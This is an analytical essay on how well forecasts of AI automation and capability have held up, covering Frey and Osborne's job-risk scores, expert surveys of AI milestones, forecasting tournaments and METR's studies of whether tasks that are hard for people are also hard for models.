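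They first gave American workers in the survey the scores that Frey and Osborne had calculated for their occupations, then estimated how those scores varied with the workers' tasks, education and other characteristics. They used the result to predict a new score for every worker in 21 countries, and kept 70% as the threshold for high risk. On average, 9% of workers exceeded it, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. The American figure was also 9%, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47%.

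Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of being automatable, but only 24% of these clerks did their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the figures were 92% and 4%.

The 9% is less independent of the 47% than it looks, because Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's scores and so inherited any mistakes about what machines could do. Their method also pulls scores towards the average, as such predictions generally do. If the survey had contained no useful information, every worker would have received the average score, and with an average below 70%, nobody would have been classed as at high risk. Some of the fall from 47% to 9% probably comes from this effect, which the paper doesn't separate from the effect of looking at individual tasks.

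A later OECD paper covering 32 countries estimated that 14% of jobs were highly vulnerable and another 32% "quite" vulnerable, according to the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018).

Ten years after their original forecast, Frey and Osborne (2023), in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, objected to forecasting which jobs machines will take by counting the tasks that machines can do. Electric streetlights made the lamplighter's work so simple that children could do it, and then substations took over the switching, without anyone building a robot to carry a ladder and climb lampposts. A forecaster who had gone through the lamplighter's tasks would have thought the job safe. Similarly, face-to-face contact won't protect a salesperson whose customers are happy to order online. The objection is sound, and it also applies to their 2013 labels, since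 they gave a 1 only to jobs whose tasks they thought machines could all do. They had tried to allow for simplified tasks, but it is difficult to anticipate a simplification that nobody has invented yet.

### Language models and the bottlenecks

By 2023 language models had eased two of the three bottlenecks. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and other programs were producing images and computer code on request. Frey and Osborne had listed journalists, scientists, software engineers and art directors among the jobs at low risk of automation.

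Frey and Osborne responded by narrowing what they counted as bottlenecks to automation. On social intelligence, they accepted that AI might replace people in many virtual settings, so that "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be automated". They expected telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to disappear, but expected people to keep handling long relationships that benefit from meeting in person. A company might let AI negotiate with its small suppliers and keep a human manager for the large ones.

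On creativity, they distinguished recombining old ideas from having new ones. A model could write another Batman plot, but they doubted that anyone could have prompted it to produce Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal he exhibited as sculpture. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology suited "sequels rather than breakthroughs". They reasoned that training works best with a clear goal, such as the score in a video game, and that nobody can define such a goal for something entirely new.

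They changed their minds least about physical work, citing Moravec's paradox and adding that errors there do more harm. A driving error can kill someone, while a made-up reference in a chatbot's essay does little damage. Still, they had become more cautious about predicting automated driving since 2013, when they put transport workers in the first wave of jobs to be automated.

Frey and Osborne concluded that, without major breakthroughs, the bottlenecks they had identified in 2013 would continue to constrain automation for the foreseeable future. They also thought that language models might not improve far beyond those of 2023, because training text was running short and training was expensive. This second forecast has held up poorly. In 2013 they had used mathematicians, who develop new principles, as an example of workers protected by their creativity, and by October 2026 OpenAI was releasing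 hundreds of machine-written mathematics manuscripts.

It is harder to say whether Frey and Osborne's main conclusion was wrong. Mathematicians do more than prove theorems, and proofs have the clear goal that Frey and Osborne thought creative work lacked. They could also defend the conclusion by pointing to their condition about breakthroughs, because they didn't say in advance what would count as one.

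### An index based on Moravec's paradox

Jacob Schaal of the London School of Economics tried to avoid forecasts that become outdated as soon as machines improve. His October 2025 paper, *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, rates tasks on four features that are supposed to make them easier or harder for AI in general. He took the theory from Erdil's essay on evolution and Moravec's paradox. Three language models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored about 19,000 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on each feature, where 2 means most automatable.

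| Feature | Example scored 0 | Example scored 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in performance among equally trained workers | Little: taking routine blood samples | Much: designing trading algorithms |
| Abundance of digital data | Scarce: adjusting machinery by feel and sound | Plentiful: debugging software |
| Tacit knowledge | Much: inspecting a venue for an event | Little: copying paper forms into a spreadsheet |
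| Algorithmic efficiency | Large advantage for the human brain: repairing plumbing | Small advantage: writing software documentation |

A task's score is the average of its four feature scores, so a task with scores of 2, 2, 0 and 2 gets 1.5. To score an occupation, Schaal averaged its task scores, counting core tasks twice, and then averaged the results across the models. Tacit knowledge often lowers a task's score when other features raise it. For example, work at which some professionals far outperform others tends to take years of experience, so it gains points for variation and loses them for tacit knowledge.

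The most exposed occupations included online merchants, logistics analysts, graphic designers and market research analysts. Riggers, power-line repairers and quarry rock splitters were among the least exposed. By broad category, management, science and technology jobs ranked as most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs as least exposed. This is nearly the reverse of Frey and Osborne's order. Frey and Osborne also found that better-paid jobs were safer, whereas Schaal found that they were more exposed.

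The low ranking of construction is poor evidence for Moravec's paradox, because Schaal told the models to give a task 0 for algorithmic efficiency if it required significant physical manipulation. Schaal also told them to ignore current technological limitations, but the data score depends on how much digital data exists now. If companies record enough plumbers at work, plumbing's data score should rise.

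Schaal's checks compare ratings with other ratings. Scores from the OpenAI and Anthropic models had a correlation of 0.81, which may partly reflect similar training data. Scores from Google's model matched the others' less closely, and it rated almost anyone called a "technician" as highly exposed, including forest technicians. Schaal's index had a correlation of 0.72 with a 2024 index by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which estimated where language models could save workers time.

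Schaal cites evidence that the Eloundou index matches how people use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, with a correlation above 0.7. This doesn't establish that his own index matches use, because if one index has a correlation of 0.72 with a second, and the second has a correlation of 0.7 with actual use, the first could have a correlation of about zero with use. He also cites a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among young workers in the occupations rated most exposed on the Eloundou index. He did not test his own index against later changes in employment, and says it remains to be seen how well the index will last.

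### Cost, law and demand

Even a perfect rating of what machines can do would not be enough to forecast employment. Frey and Osborne said in 2013 that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would be lost, although people often read their 47% figure that way. A restaurant has no reason to replace a worker who costs $15 an hour with a dishwashing robot that rents for $20. Laws also affect whether machines can be used, and California and Nevada were then still changing theirs to allow driverless cars. Arntz and colleagues add that workers can switch to other tasks when a machine takes over some of theirs.

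Employment in an exposed job can even grow if demand rises enough. If AI halves the time it takes to edit a book and publishers bring out the same number of books, they need half as many hours of editing. If lower costs lead them to bring out three times as many books, they need 50% more hours than before.

Levy and Murnane open their book with a March 1964 memorandum to President Johnson. In it, a committee that included two present or future Nobel laureates warned that computers would probably soon create mass unemployment. Two years later, American unemployment was below 4%.

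Workers can also lose income without losing their jobs. Frey and Osborne compare language models to satellite navigation, which allowed people who didn't know a city's streets to compete with taxi drivers. When Uber entered a city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10%, but the number of jobs did not fall. Pay could fall even in work that machines can't do. If enough students choose plumbing over accountancy because an index ranks it as safe, plumbers' pay will fall.

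## Expert surveys with dated milestones

Frey and Osborne gave a time frame of "perhaps a decade or two" for their forecast, so nobody can say exactly when it will have failed. In May and June 2016, a team led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked AI researchers when each of 32 milestones would become feasible for a machine. The milestones included folding laundry, writing a bestseller and beating the best players of the computer game StarCraft 2. Ten years later, we can check many of the answers.

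For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Most respondents worked in universities, and they were slightly less senior and less cited than those who didn't reply. Each person answered questions about four milestones chosen at random, so between 24 and 52 people considered each milestone, and only 30 considered laundry.

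AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". The team told researchers to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. This separates what machines can do from what anyone wants them to do, but it makes the forecasts harder to score. If a laboratory builds a robot that folds laundry, the task must have been feasible for about a year or more, but if no laboratory tries, we learn very little about whether the task is feasible.

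The team asked about each milestone in two ways. They asked some researchers how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and others how likely it was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two groups' answers should have agreed, but they often didn't. For example, the median researcher in the first group gave AI a 50% chance of composing a top-40 song within ten years, while the median in the second group was 27.5%.

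Fifteen of the 32 milestones, including the song, a LEGO task and a running race, had a median of exactly ten years on the date question. Ten years is a natural answer for someone who isn't sure, so the researchers may have had only a rough order in mind.

### Levermore's scoring

Levermore (2023) scored the answers to the date question in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year between a task becoming feasible and a laboratory carrying it out, so he checked the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He judged that machines had publicly achieved 10 of the 32 milestones, while the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. His verdicts were partly subjective, and his 90% range for the true number was 7 to 15.

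He also calculated a Brier score, which measures how close a set of probabilities came to what happened. It is the average squared difference between the forecaster's probability for each milestone and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Levermore rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%. This put 24 milestones at 10%, of which six happened, and seven at 50%. The only one at 90% was winning the World Series of Poker, which he judged that AI could do. The score was therefore

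(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21.

He thought the rounding was somewhat unfair to the researchers. But drawing straight lines between their three dates instead of rounding gives almost the same score (0.22).

The researchers judged the overall pace well. Their score would have worsened to about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner.

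The order in which AI masters tasks matters more than the pace to anyone who wants to know what it will master next. Levermore tested whether the researchers could predict this order by randomly reassigning their forecasts among the milestones, which gave a score of 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that they knew which areas would progress fastest. But he reshuffled the forecasts only once, and the result was worse than average. With his rounding, the average score across all possible reshufflings is about 0.27, and about 11% of them do at least as well as the researchers. Someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. So the researchers predicted well how many milestones machines would reach, but there is little evidence that they could predict which ones.

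The researchers' mistakes followed a pattern, however. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. They had given eight milestones at least a 50% chance of being feasible by then. AI reached four of these: poker, sorting long lists of numbers, grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects and answering factual questions with the help of the web. The other four were laundry, StarCraft 2, Angry Birds and learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play.

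Of the six milestones that came early, all with medians of ten years, five involved language or code: transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, explaining a program's moves in a game, and answering two kinds of open-ended question. The same advances in language models helped with several of these, so a forecaster's accuracy on most of the list would have depended on whether they foresaw those advances.

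Some verdicts depend on strict readings of the wording. Levermore judged that AI had not beaten professional testers at all Atari games. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard set, but that set leaves out hundreds of Atari games. About three months after ChatGPT's release, he also judged that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. A more generous judge would have found text tasks even further ahead of the forecasts.

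### Five milestones after ten years

The 32 milestones include three physical tasks and two that consist of hard mathematical proofs or problems. The table shows the status of these five in October 2026. The dates in brackets are counted from mid-2016.

| Milestone | Median on the date question | Median in the published paper | Achieved by October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | 5.5 years (late 2021) | 5.6 years | Apparently not |
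| Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 km race through city streets, with a two-legged robot | 10 years (mid-2026) | 11.8 years | Almost certainly |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with non-specialised robot hardware | 10 years (mid-2026) | 8.4 years | Apparently not |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates | 35 years (2051) | 33.8 years | Very probably |
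| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for top journals, including coming up with the theorems | 50 years (2066) | 43.4 years | In part |

The two sets of medians differ because Grace and her colleagues used the answers to both questions. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Levermore used only the date question and took the middle answer. On the date question, 28 of the 32 milestones had a median of ten years or less, compared with only 20 in the published paper.

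In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The human record was 57:20. The robot averaged 11:57 per 5 km, faster than the 12:35 Joshua Cheptegei ran on a track in 2020.

The race doesn't match the survey's wording exactly, since the researchers were asked about a 5 km race and about beating the fastest runners rather than their record times. But a robot that can hold this pace for 21 km can presumably hold it for 5 km, and no human could have kept up with it. The robot record over 100 metres is weaker evidence for this milestone because a sprinting robot might not have enough battery or cooling for 5 km.

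The researchers' date for the race was therefore very good. A year earlier, their forecast might have looked hopeless, since the robot that won the April 2025 half marathon took about 2 hours 40 minutes, a pace of about 38 minutes for 5 km, which many casual joggers could beat. Within a year, robots were faster than the world record. By the survey's definition, the task was probably already feasible in April 2025.

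Laundry is the clearest case of a physical task that took longer than the researchers expected. Several companies have shown robots folding clothes, but none appears to have publicly matched a shop employee for both quality and speed. How wrong the forecast was depends on which question the researchers answered. The median researcher who answered the date question thought there was a 90% chance that the task would be feasible within ten years, which was a serious mistake. The median answer to the chance question was 55%, which is close to even odds, so a miss is unsurprising.

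The LEGO task is harder than it sounds because it covers any set, including those with thousands of pieces, and rules out hardware designed for the job. Robots have assembled simple brick structures, but apparently none can complete the full task.

AI reached the survey's mathematics milestone much earlier than the researchers expected. They had given it only a 10% chance of happening within 15 years, by 2031. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam problems from December 2024, on which the best student had scored 90. This was the company's own result on problems that were almost a year old, and the model used a great deal of computing. But the survey set no limit on computing, and other models have since solved harder problems.

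The theorem milestone is more demanding. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts suggest that a model can prove many new results, some of which may be good enough for leading journals. But the company supplied the problems, and the milestone includes coming up with the theorems. It is also unclear whether a model that solved only a minority of the problems is proving theorems "routinely". Mathematicians still need time to check and referee the work. The researchers gave this milestone a 10% chance within ten years on the date question and 5% on the chance question, so even partial success in 2026 is early.

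In 2016, the researchers expected machines to master laundry first, running and LEGO next, and mathematics decades later. Moravec's paradox suggests the opposite order. A forecaster who trusted it would have been right that machines would win the Putnam mathematics competition before they could fold laundry as well as a shop employee. But the paradox gave no reason to expect a robot to outrun every human before it could fold shirts. Differences in simulation and hardware explain that better. The paradox also implies that the Putnam should be easy for machines because it is hard for people, which doesn't explain why models did well at it only in the 2020s.

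### Later rounds of the survey

Grace ran the survey again in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results from 2022, when 738 researchers took part, and 2023, when 2,778 did. The 2023 round added seven tasks to the original 32 and received about 250 answers for each task, far more than in 2016.

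ChatGPT came out between those two rounds. The forecasts became earlier for 21 of the 32 original tasks and later for 11, and the average date moved one year closer. On the date question, the forecast for a bestselling book moved about six years closer and the forecast for the 5 km race about three and a half. The forecasts for laundry, LEGO and publishable theorems each moved by less than a year. The change for the race may be a fluke, because chance alone would produce about one change that convincing among 32 tasks. There is no sign that the success of chatbots made researchers expect machines to prove publishable theorems sooner.

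Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had become later. Part of this shift comes from the method rather than from growing pessimism among researchers. The team kept every task on the list, whether or not a machine had already done it, and fitted curves that could not put the 50% date before the survey. In 2016, researchers expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker by about 2020. The 2023 forecast had to be later than that, even if every researcher thought the task was already feasible.

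In 2023 the researchers thought AI would more likely than not be able to do all but six of the 39 tasks within ten years. The exceptions included wiring a new house, writing a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference, and solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems, and if the model needed no further human help, AI will have reached one of the milestones the researchers thought were furthest away within three years of the forecast. The failure of the papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned from AI agents is consistent with the forecast for machine-learning research.

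The most recent round took place in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), the 1,580 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In 2016 the date had been 2061. In the 2024 round, the date was 2098 when the team asked about automating every occupation instead. The 56-year gap between 2042 and 2098 is a reason not to take either date literally, since if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, there would seem to be no need for human workers.

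The people who answer may also not be those who know most. Portfolio reports the team's warning that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where the team finds its names. In 2023, the share of people working in industry was already only 61% as high among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers at the leading companies may know about results a year before others do, but they may also have reasons to be too optimistic about their employers' work.

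### Underestimated benchmarks

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared AI specialists with "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well on earlier forecasting questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part in a tournament in 2022, and that 38 of its questions, on climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI, had been settled by mid-2025. Overall, the specialists and superforecasters did about equally well.

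Superforecasters did worse on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that models scored much higher than forecasters had expected on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. A good record on elections or wars may not help much when the relevant evidence is in machine-learning papers, and in the summer of 2022 few people outside the field had used a good language model.

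More recent forecasts had a similar problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from November and December 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

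The percentages make the surprise look larger than it was. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five when the experts expected about two. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two. The experts still underestimated the best model's score, but two additional problems are a poor measure of how much AI had improved.

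The institute asked about a less fragile measure in April and May 2026. The research group METR estimates the longest software tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that the best model would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. The model had achieved more than 80% of the predicted increase with over seven months of the year left.

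These results give good reason to expect progress on computer-based tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming to be faster than experts predict. They provide no evidence about whether experts are too pessimistic about robots. The institute's panel has also answered questions about robotics, but the errors reported so far all concern work done on a computer.

### Digital and physical errors

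By February 2023, game-playing had fallen further behind the researchers' forecasts than robotics had. With Levermore's rounding, the forecasts implied 2.7 successes among the seven game-playing milestones, but only the poker milestone was met. They implied 0.7 successes among the three physical tasks, and there were none. Games are as digital as mathematics, so this counts against the view that experts underestimate digital progress and overestimate physical progress.

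The games probably fell behind because laboratories lost interest. DeepMind and OpenAI had both become known partly for programs that played games, then put much more of their effort into language models. A top laboratory might have been able to build a program that beat the best human Angry Birds players within a year if it had wanted to. Levermore could count only what laboratories had announced, and he warned that this made his total conservative. His results therefore also reflected what laboratories chose to work on.

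Laboratories are still interested in laundry, so neglect can't explain that failure. But three physical tasks are too few to establish a general pattern. Even if the researchers' rounded probabilities of 50%, 10% and 10% had been exactly right, and the tasks independent, the chance of none happening by early 2023 would have been about 40%. The race has since been won roughly on time, laundry is about five years late, and LEGO is only just due.

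Comparing these with the mathematical tasks is also unfair because the forecasts were for such different dates. The researchers expected the mathematical milestones to take 35 and 50 years, so after ten years those forecasts could prove too pessimistic but not yet too optimistic. A 5.5-year forecast, like the one for laundry, could already prove too optimistic because its date had passed. Even if researchers had guessed at random, a check in 2026 would find many of their long forecasts too pessimistic and many of their short ones too optimistic.

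It is fairer to compare milestones with the same forecast. Of the 15 with a ten-year median, 13 were digital and two were physical. By February 2023, machines had reached six of the digital milestones and neither of the physical ones. Slower progress in robotics would produce a difference in this direction, but if six successes were distributed at random among the 15 milestones, both physical ones would remain unmet about a third of the time.

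The strongest evidence of a real difference is how early the mathematical milestones came. One took less than ten years, against a median forecast of 35. No physical forecast in the survey was too pessimistic by nearly as much, but none of the three physical medians was longer than ten years, so an error that large was hardly possible. The 2023 question about wiring a house will be a better test, because the researchers put that more than ten years away.

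### Who chose the milestones

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues developed their questions through interviews with machine-learning researchers, so it isn't surprising that many of the milestones were things such researchers already worked on. Seven were about playing games, and AI Impacts' description of the Angry Birds task mentions an existing competition for programs. Only three tasks needed a robot: folding shirts, running and assembling LEGO. None involved cooking, cleaning a room, caring for a patient or repairing anything, so a forecast for "robots" based on this survey covers only those three tasks.

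The choice of milestones also affects how accurate forecasts appear. A useful milestone is something machines can't yet do but might do within the respondents' lifetimes. This excludes the thousands of tasks machines had already mastered by 2016 and the many that nobody expected them to master soon. Forecasts for both groups would probably have been right. The list also omitted whatever nobody had thought of. It had separate tasks for translation, essays, factual questions and Python, but none for a single program that could attempt them all, which people were using by 2023.

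Later surveys can have an even narrower focus. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey by the website AI Digest that helps track a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and their abilities then surge. Questions about programming suit that purpose. But because the survey provides detailed forecasts for programmers and almost none for plumbers, it is little help in predicting which of the two will face automation first.

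Epoch AI took a broader approach to robots, rating the best available robot of any shape on concrete tasks from industry, households and navigation. It excluded robots that follow a script or that a person controls remotely. Epoch AI still had to choose the tasks, but a survey that asked experts for dates on a list like this would provide many more forecasts about physical tasks to check.

Even a balanced list of milestones would need consistent standards. In the 2016 survey, the laundry robot had to match the median shop employee, the running robot had to beat the fastest people in the world, and the Putnam program had to match the best students, but a program learning a new computer game only had to play as well as a novice. Robots would have reached the running milestone somewhat earlier, though perhaps by only a few months, if they had only needed to keep up with a median adult. They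 might have reached the laundry milestone on time if they had been allowed to take all night to fold.

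## Tests of whether human difficulty predicts machine difficulty

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan complains that people repeat the paradox as a fact although nobody has tested it. A full test would need a fair sample of tasks, and no such sample seems to exist. But several teams have compared people and machines on the same tasks in narrower fields. They mostly found that machines fail more often at tasks that are harder for people, which is the opposite of the paradox.

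### Software tasks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured human difficulty by how long a task takes people. Working mostly at METR, they assembled 170 tasks in software and AI research, which took people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to say which of four files is a shell script (three seconds). A longer one is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, then write a program that does it (56 minutes). One of the longest is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (eight hours).

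Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks. The researchers estimated times for 21 tasks that nobody had successfully timed. Each model tried each task about eight times.

Models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate across all the models and compared it with the logarithm of the human time. The R² was about 0.8, so human time accounted for roughly four-fifths of the variation in success. The correlation was about −0.9. If the popular version of the paradox were true of software, the correlation would be positive, and models would be better at speeding up the trading tool than at picking out the shell script.

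Kwa and colleagues use this relationship to define a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. Their formula is

odds of success = e^(β × log₂(h / t)),

where t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's time horizon and β is how strongly success depends on length. METR's average value for β is about 0.6, so the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task doubles in length. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about 86% of 15-minute tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks. The decline is gradual, so the model still fails at about one in seven tasks that take a person a quarter of an hour.

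The strong fit partly reflects the choice of tasks. They take people from a second to more than a day, and a correlation is usually weaker over a narrower range. Kwa and colleagues say that tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for models. They also wrote the 66 shortest tasks to measure models from before 2023, so they had a reason to include tasks that weak models could sometimes do. This added tasks that are easy for both people and models, a category that Narayanan says researchers usually neglect.

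Time is also an incomplete measure of human difficulty. Kwa and colleagues counted only successful attempts, so a task that most people fail and a few finish quickly would look easy. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. Many of the failures came from a lack of relevant expertise or effort, so it is reasonable not to treat them all as signs of a hard task.

The result also depends on whom the researchers time. When METR timed people on some real repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. Among tasks that took people equally long, models also did worse on "messier" ones, such as those that were unusual or set in a changing environment.

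By 2026 the tasks had also become too short for the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks, which still come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Measuring how long people take on the tasks in every new benchmark is expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating these times from models' performance, using a scale of machine difficulty calibrated to human times. The method relies on tasks harder for people also being harder for models, so it could give misleading estimates in fields where nobody has checked this.

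### Driving, video and computer use

METR researchers used existing benchmarks to check several other fields. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the relationship was strong in some fields and almost absent in others.

| Benchmark | Measure of human difficulty | Relationship with model success |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | Estimated solving time | Strong |
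| METR's software tasks | Mostly measured solving time | Moderately strong |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | Time reported by experts | Apparently strong for GPT-4 Turbo, weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | Length of the video | Weak |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Price of the job | No significant relationship for OpenAI's o1 |

The time estimates for LiveCodeBench are rough because Thomas Kwa based them on how long similar problems had taken him when he practised for job interviews.

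METR suggests that length matters when a longer task has more steps and the model has to get all of them right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. But a question about an hour-long film may need no more steps than one about a short clip. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes, and still answered 67% correctly for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Video length is also a poor measure of human difficulty, because a person who can skip through an hour-long film doesn't need an hour to answer a question about it.

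The price of a freelance job didn't predict success on it. This result is harder to dismiss, because clients presumably pay more for work that is harder or takes longer, and the jobs resemble METR's other software tasks. METR's researchers were surprised by the result and had no explanation.

The time people need for a task was also a poor guide to which fields a model would do well in. In early 2025, models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* cites OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of them, while the best systems of the time completed a little over 40%. Yet models could already find information in texts that most people would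 need days to read.

The paradox predicts a difference in this direction, but poor tools may have caused part of it. Researchers who examined 550 failures on OSWorld found that more than three-quarters involved clicking in the wrong place. METR found that computer-use horizons were about two years behind the others but growing about as fast.

Games differ even more. Chess, Go and poker all take people years to master, but METR dates the first superhuman programs to 1997 for chess, 2016 for Go and 2017 to 2019 for poker. In 1990, knowing how hard these games are for people would not have led anyone to expect a gap of about twenty years between chess and the other two.

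METR found the slowest progress in driving. It used reports from Tesla owners on how far their cars went before a person had to take over, and converted the distances into times by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. The horizon doubled about every 20 months. At that rate it would grow eightfold in five years, compared with about 33,000-fold for a horizon that doubled every four months.

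The driving figures measure reliability and don't test whether human difficulty predicts failure. METR assumed a constant chance of failure per minute, which made a two-hour drive more likely to fail than a one-hour drive. For a person, the second hour is usually no harder than the first. Owners may also use the software only where they expect it to work. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to check.

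The only other physical tasks in the comparison were 18 from RLBench, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things such as opening drawers. METR used the length of the demonstrations as the time a human would need. It had no results for individual tasks, so it couldn't check whether longer tasks were harder for the robot.

### Mistakes on easy questions

People can also judge difficulty directly instead of timing tasks. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested several families of language models on questions ranging from simple sums and anagrams to advanced science. They compared the models' mistakes with how hard people find such questions.

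They found that questions that were easy for people were generally easy for the models too. But even the larger models, and those trained to follow instructions, had no range of easy questions where they made no mistakes or where people reliably spotted the mistakes. A model might get 95% of the easy questions right and 40% of the hard ones (these figures are invented). Human difficulty would then predict its average performance well, but users would still get a wrong answer to one easy question in twenty.

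Moravec's paradox would require models to fail easy problems more often than hard ones. Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, which announced this result, says that the models' performance does not match people's perception of difficulty. This is true in the sense that a model can solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one, but that is not enough to show the paradox.

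The result also matters for anyone compiling a list of solved tasks, because when these models solved a hard problem, they were more likely to solve easier ones but didn't always do so.

Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar mistakes by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal. The examples show that the leading models of late 2024 could still get easy questions wrong, but not how often they did.

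In METR's results for GPQA, the best models made few mistakes, and these had little to do with how long the questions took experts. METR wants to investigate whether some answers in the answer key are wrong. If so, a model would lose marks on both easy and hard questions however good it was. Human difficulty may therefore predict models' mistakes best while they still fail many of the questions in a field, and less well once they get nearly everything right.

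### Eighteen scales instead of one

A reader of the forum post about selection bias suggested that tasks make several kinds of demand, each with its own scale, but he had to invent the ratings. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built and tested such a system, called ADeLe, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions for rating a question on 18 scales, from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and its "volume", which is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. METR's measure of difficulty is therefore only one of the 18. They also recorded how hard the answer would be to guess, because a multiple-choice question is easier to get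 right by luck.

OpenAI's GPT-4o used these instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and discussed their differences until they agreed. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 across the scales.

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeded half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales were no higher than that level. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand is twice the model's ability on that scale. Its high ability on the third scale doesn't make up for the shortfall.

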